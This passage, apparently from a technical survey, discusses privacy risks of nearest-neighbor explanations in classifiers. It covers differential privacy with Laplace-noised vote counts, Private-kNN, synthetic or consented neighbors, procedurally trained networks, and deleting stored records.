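This display still includes the weight of 1 that reveals membership, and the label next to it can reveal something the viewer didn't know. Someone who knew all of a colleague's census answers except income could read the colleague's income bracket beside that weight.

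Showing only the total weight of each class would hide individual records better. A single record adds at most 1 to a total, which is hard to notice in a total of 1,000 but easy to notice in a total of 2. Unusual people would again have the least protection, because few records resemble theirs and the totals are therefore small.

### Noisy votes and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system releases. A randomized procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set of outputs $S$,

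$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. If an observer starts out 50% sure that a person is in the data, an output with $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise that to at most 73%. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the limit is 99.3%. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the error rate in conformal prediction or the size of an image alteration.)

Suppose a hospital's classifier counts the labels of a patient's ten nearest neighbors and finds 8 "readmitted" and 2 "not readmitted". If one of the eight were missing from the data, the eleventh-nearest patient would take that place, and the counts might become 7 and 3. One record can therefore change the two counts by a total of 2. The standard method adds random noise $x$ to each count from a Laplace distribution, which has density

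$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,e^{-|x|/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\text{largest total change}}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, $\beta$ is 2. If the noise is +1.3 and −0.6, the system releases 9.3 and 1.4 in place of the true counts of 8 and 2, and the noise has a total magnitude of 1.9. Without the patient's record, the counts would be 7 and 3, and releasing the same numbers would require a total of 3.9. The released numbers are therefore $e^{(3.9 - 1.9)/2} = e$ times as likely with the patient's record as without it, which is the limit for $\varepsilon = 1$.

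The noise reverses an 8–2 vote about 6% of the time and a 6–4 vote about 28% of the time. Close votes, which indicate mixed evidence, are therefore the least reliable. Using more neighbors makes reversals less likely. With 75 neighbors, the same noise would almost never reverse a 60–15 vote.

DkNN needs more noise because one record can enter the neighbor list at every layer. With four layers, $\beta$ is 8 for a single query at $\varepsilon = 1$, which is still small compared with 300 votes. But each additional answer reveals a little more about the training records. Under the simplest accounting, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so answering 100 queries while keeping the total $\varepsilon$ at 1 requires $\beta = 800$, which is too much noise for the votes to be useful.

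*Private-kNN* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reduces this privacy loss by drawing each query's neighbors from a random sample of the private data. It also leaves about half the queries unanswered because their neighbors don't agree strongly enough. The system releases only a label for each remaining query, and these labels are used to train a second network. That network reached 91.6% accuracy on SVHN with $\varepsilon = 0.49$, compared with 92.8% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, it reached 70.8% with $\varepsilon = 2.92$, compared with 80.5%. The privacy guarantee also allows a small probability of failure. The system explains very little, since users see neither the neighbors nor the vote counts and get no answer when the vote is split.

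Later systems track the privacy loss of each record separately. In *"Private Prediction Strikes Back!"* (2023), a record can vote until it has used up its own privacy budget. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) retrieves similar private examples for a language model's prompts. Its classification tests use each example at most once, so later queries may have to rely on less similar examples. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise was about as large as the total of ten votes, and accuracy fell on a question classification task.

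In *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference*, Abouelenein and Torki (2026) add noise only once, before any queries. They sort labeled texts into buckets with locality-sensitive hashing, count the labels in each bucket, add noise to the counts and release them. Anyone can then query the noisy counts without further privacy loss. Across seven text datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 2.6% at $\varepsilon = 5$. A membership attack on the noisy counts was right 53.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hashing without noise did not prevent such attacks.

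Oksuz and colleagues point out that an average close to 50% can hide serious leaks, because an attack might identify 1% of members with near certainty and guess on the rest. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 5$ wouldn't rule this out, though actual leakage is often lower than the guarantee allows. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) found that leakage from Private-kNN was far below the guaranteed limit even under their strongest attacks. Repeating the same query leaked more than asking a variety of ordinary ones, so they suggest returning a stored answer to repeated queries.

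Differential privacy can protect vote counts but not a list of real neighbors. A system normally couldn't display a person's record if that record weren't in the data, so no finite $\varepsilon$ can satisfy the definition when the record is displayed.

### Synthetic, consented and public neighbors

A system could instead display synthetic records. Koskela and colleagues describe methods that generate artificial text examples under differential privacy, which anyone can then reuse without further privacy loss. These methods need a lot of computation, and researchers have tested them only on fairly simple tasks. Synthetic examples also change what the explanation means. If real records vote but users see synthetic ones, the list only illustrates the decision. If the synthetic examples vote, the list can explain the vote exactly, but it contains no real cases with known outcomes.

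Another option is to store only records from people who have agreed to have them displayed. The Nadaraya-Watson head would make this easy, because its user chooses the support set after training. However, the displayed cases are then less similar to the input. If a random 10% of people consent, the closest available case is on average the tenth closest overall. If consent is less common in some groups, their members may have no similar case available.

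Using public reference data avoids the need for consent, but such data may not exist for the task. Private-kNN keeps its records private but relies on public data to learn its representation. *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) argues that a suitable public model is often unavailable for sensitive tasks such as healthcare.

### Networks trained without real images

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, trained a network only on abstract shapes and textures generated by simple programs, so no real image influenced its weights. They then stored the network's vectors for real labeled images in a separate memory and classified new images by a k-NN vote.

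The loss of accuracy depended on the task. On ImageNet, the best of these networks reached 37.9%, compared with 47.3% for a network trained on photographs of places and 68.9% for one trained on ImageNet itself. On flowers, it reached 75.2%, compared with 59.5% for the network trained on places. On seven of ten medical image datasets, networks trained this way matched or exceeded the best results in the datasets' original paper.

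The explanations can also get worse. A network trained without images of real objects doesn't learn which parts belong together. For a photograph of a weighing scale, the nearest neighbor had similar-looking regions but showed a different kind of object.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues call a stored image private if removing it changes no prediction on the test set. Less than 0.6% of the ImageNet training images failed this criterion. But the criterion covers only the predicted labels for one set of images, while differential privacy covers every possible query. It also doesn't cover the neighbor lists, which change whenever a displayed image is removed. In a demonstration with photographs of celebrities, the system retrieved faces with similar features and expressions. Training without real images keeps information about real people out of the weights, but the memory still contains their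 photographs, and the system can display them.

### Deleting a stored case

If a person asks for their data to be deleted, a neighbor-based classifier can drop the stored vector and label immediately, so the record no longer votes or appears in any list of neighbors. DkNN also requires recomputing the calibration scores, because the deleted record may have been a neighbor of some calibration examples. A softmax head stores no records, and the only sure way to eliminate the effect of the person's data is to retrain the network without it.

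Deleting a record from memory fully removes its influence only if the network never trained on it. The networks in DkNN and DWAC normally train on the examples they store. In DWAC, a record also affects where training places the other examples, and deleting the record does not move them. Deleting a stored vector would also not remove a label that the network had memorized in its weights, as in the experiments by Maini and colleagues. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give this problem as a reason to train the network without real images.

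Deleting a record can also expose someone else, because the next-nearest record takes its place in the list. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) cites earlier findings that a record's leakage depends strongly on the training records around it. Explanations that users have saved still contain the deleted record, and comparing an old list with a new one for the same input would show which record is missing.
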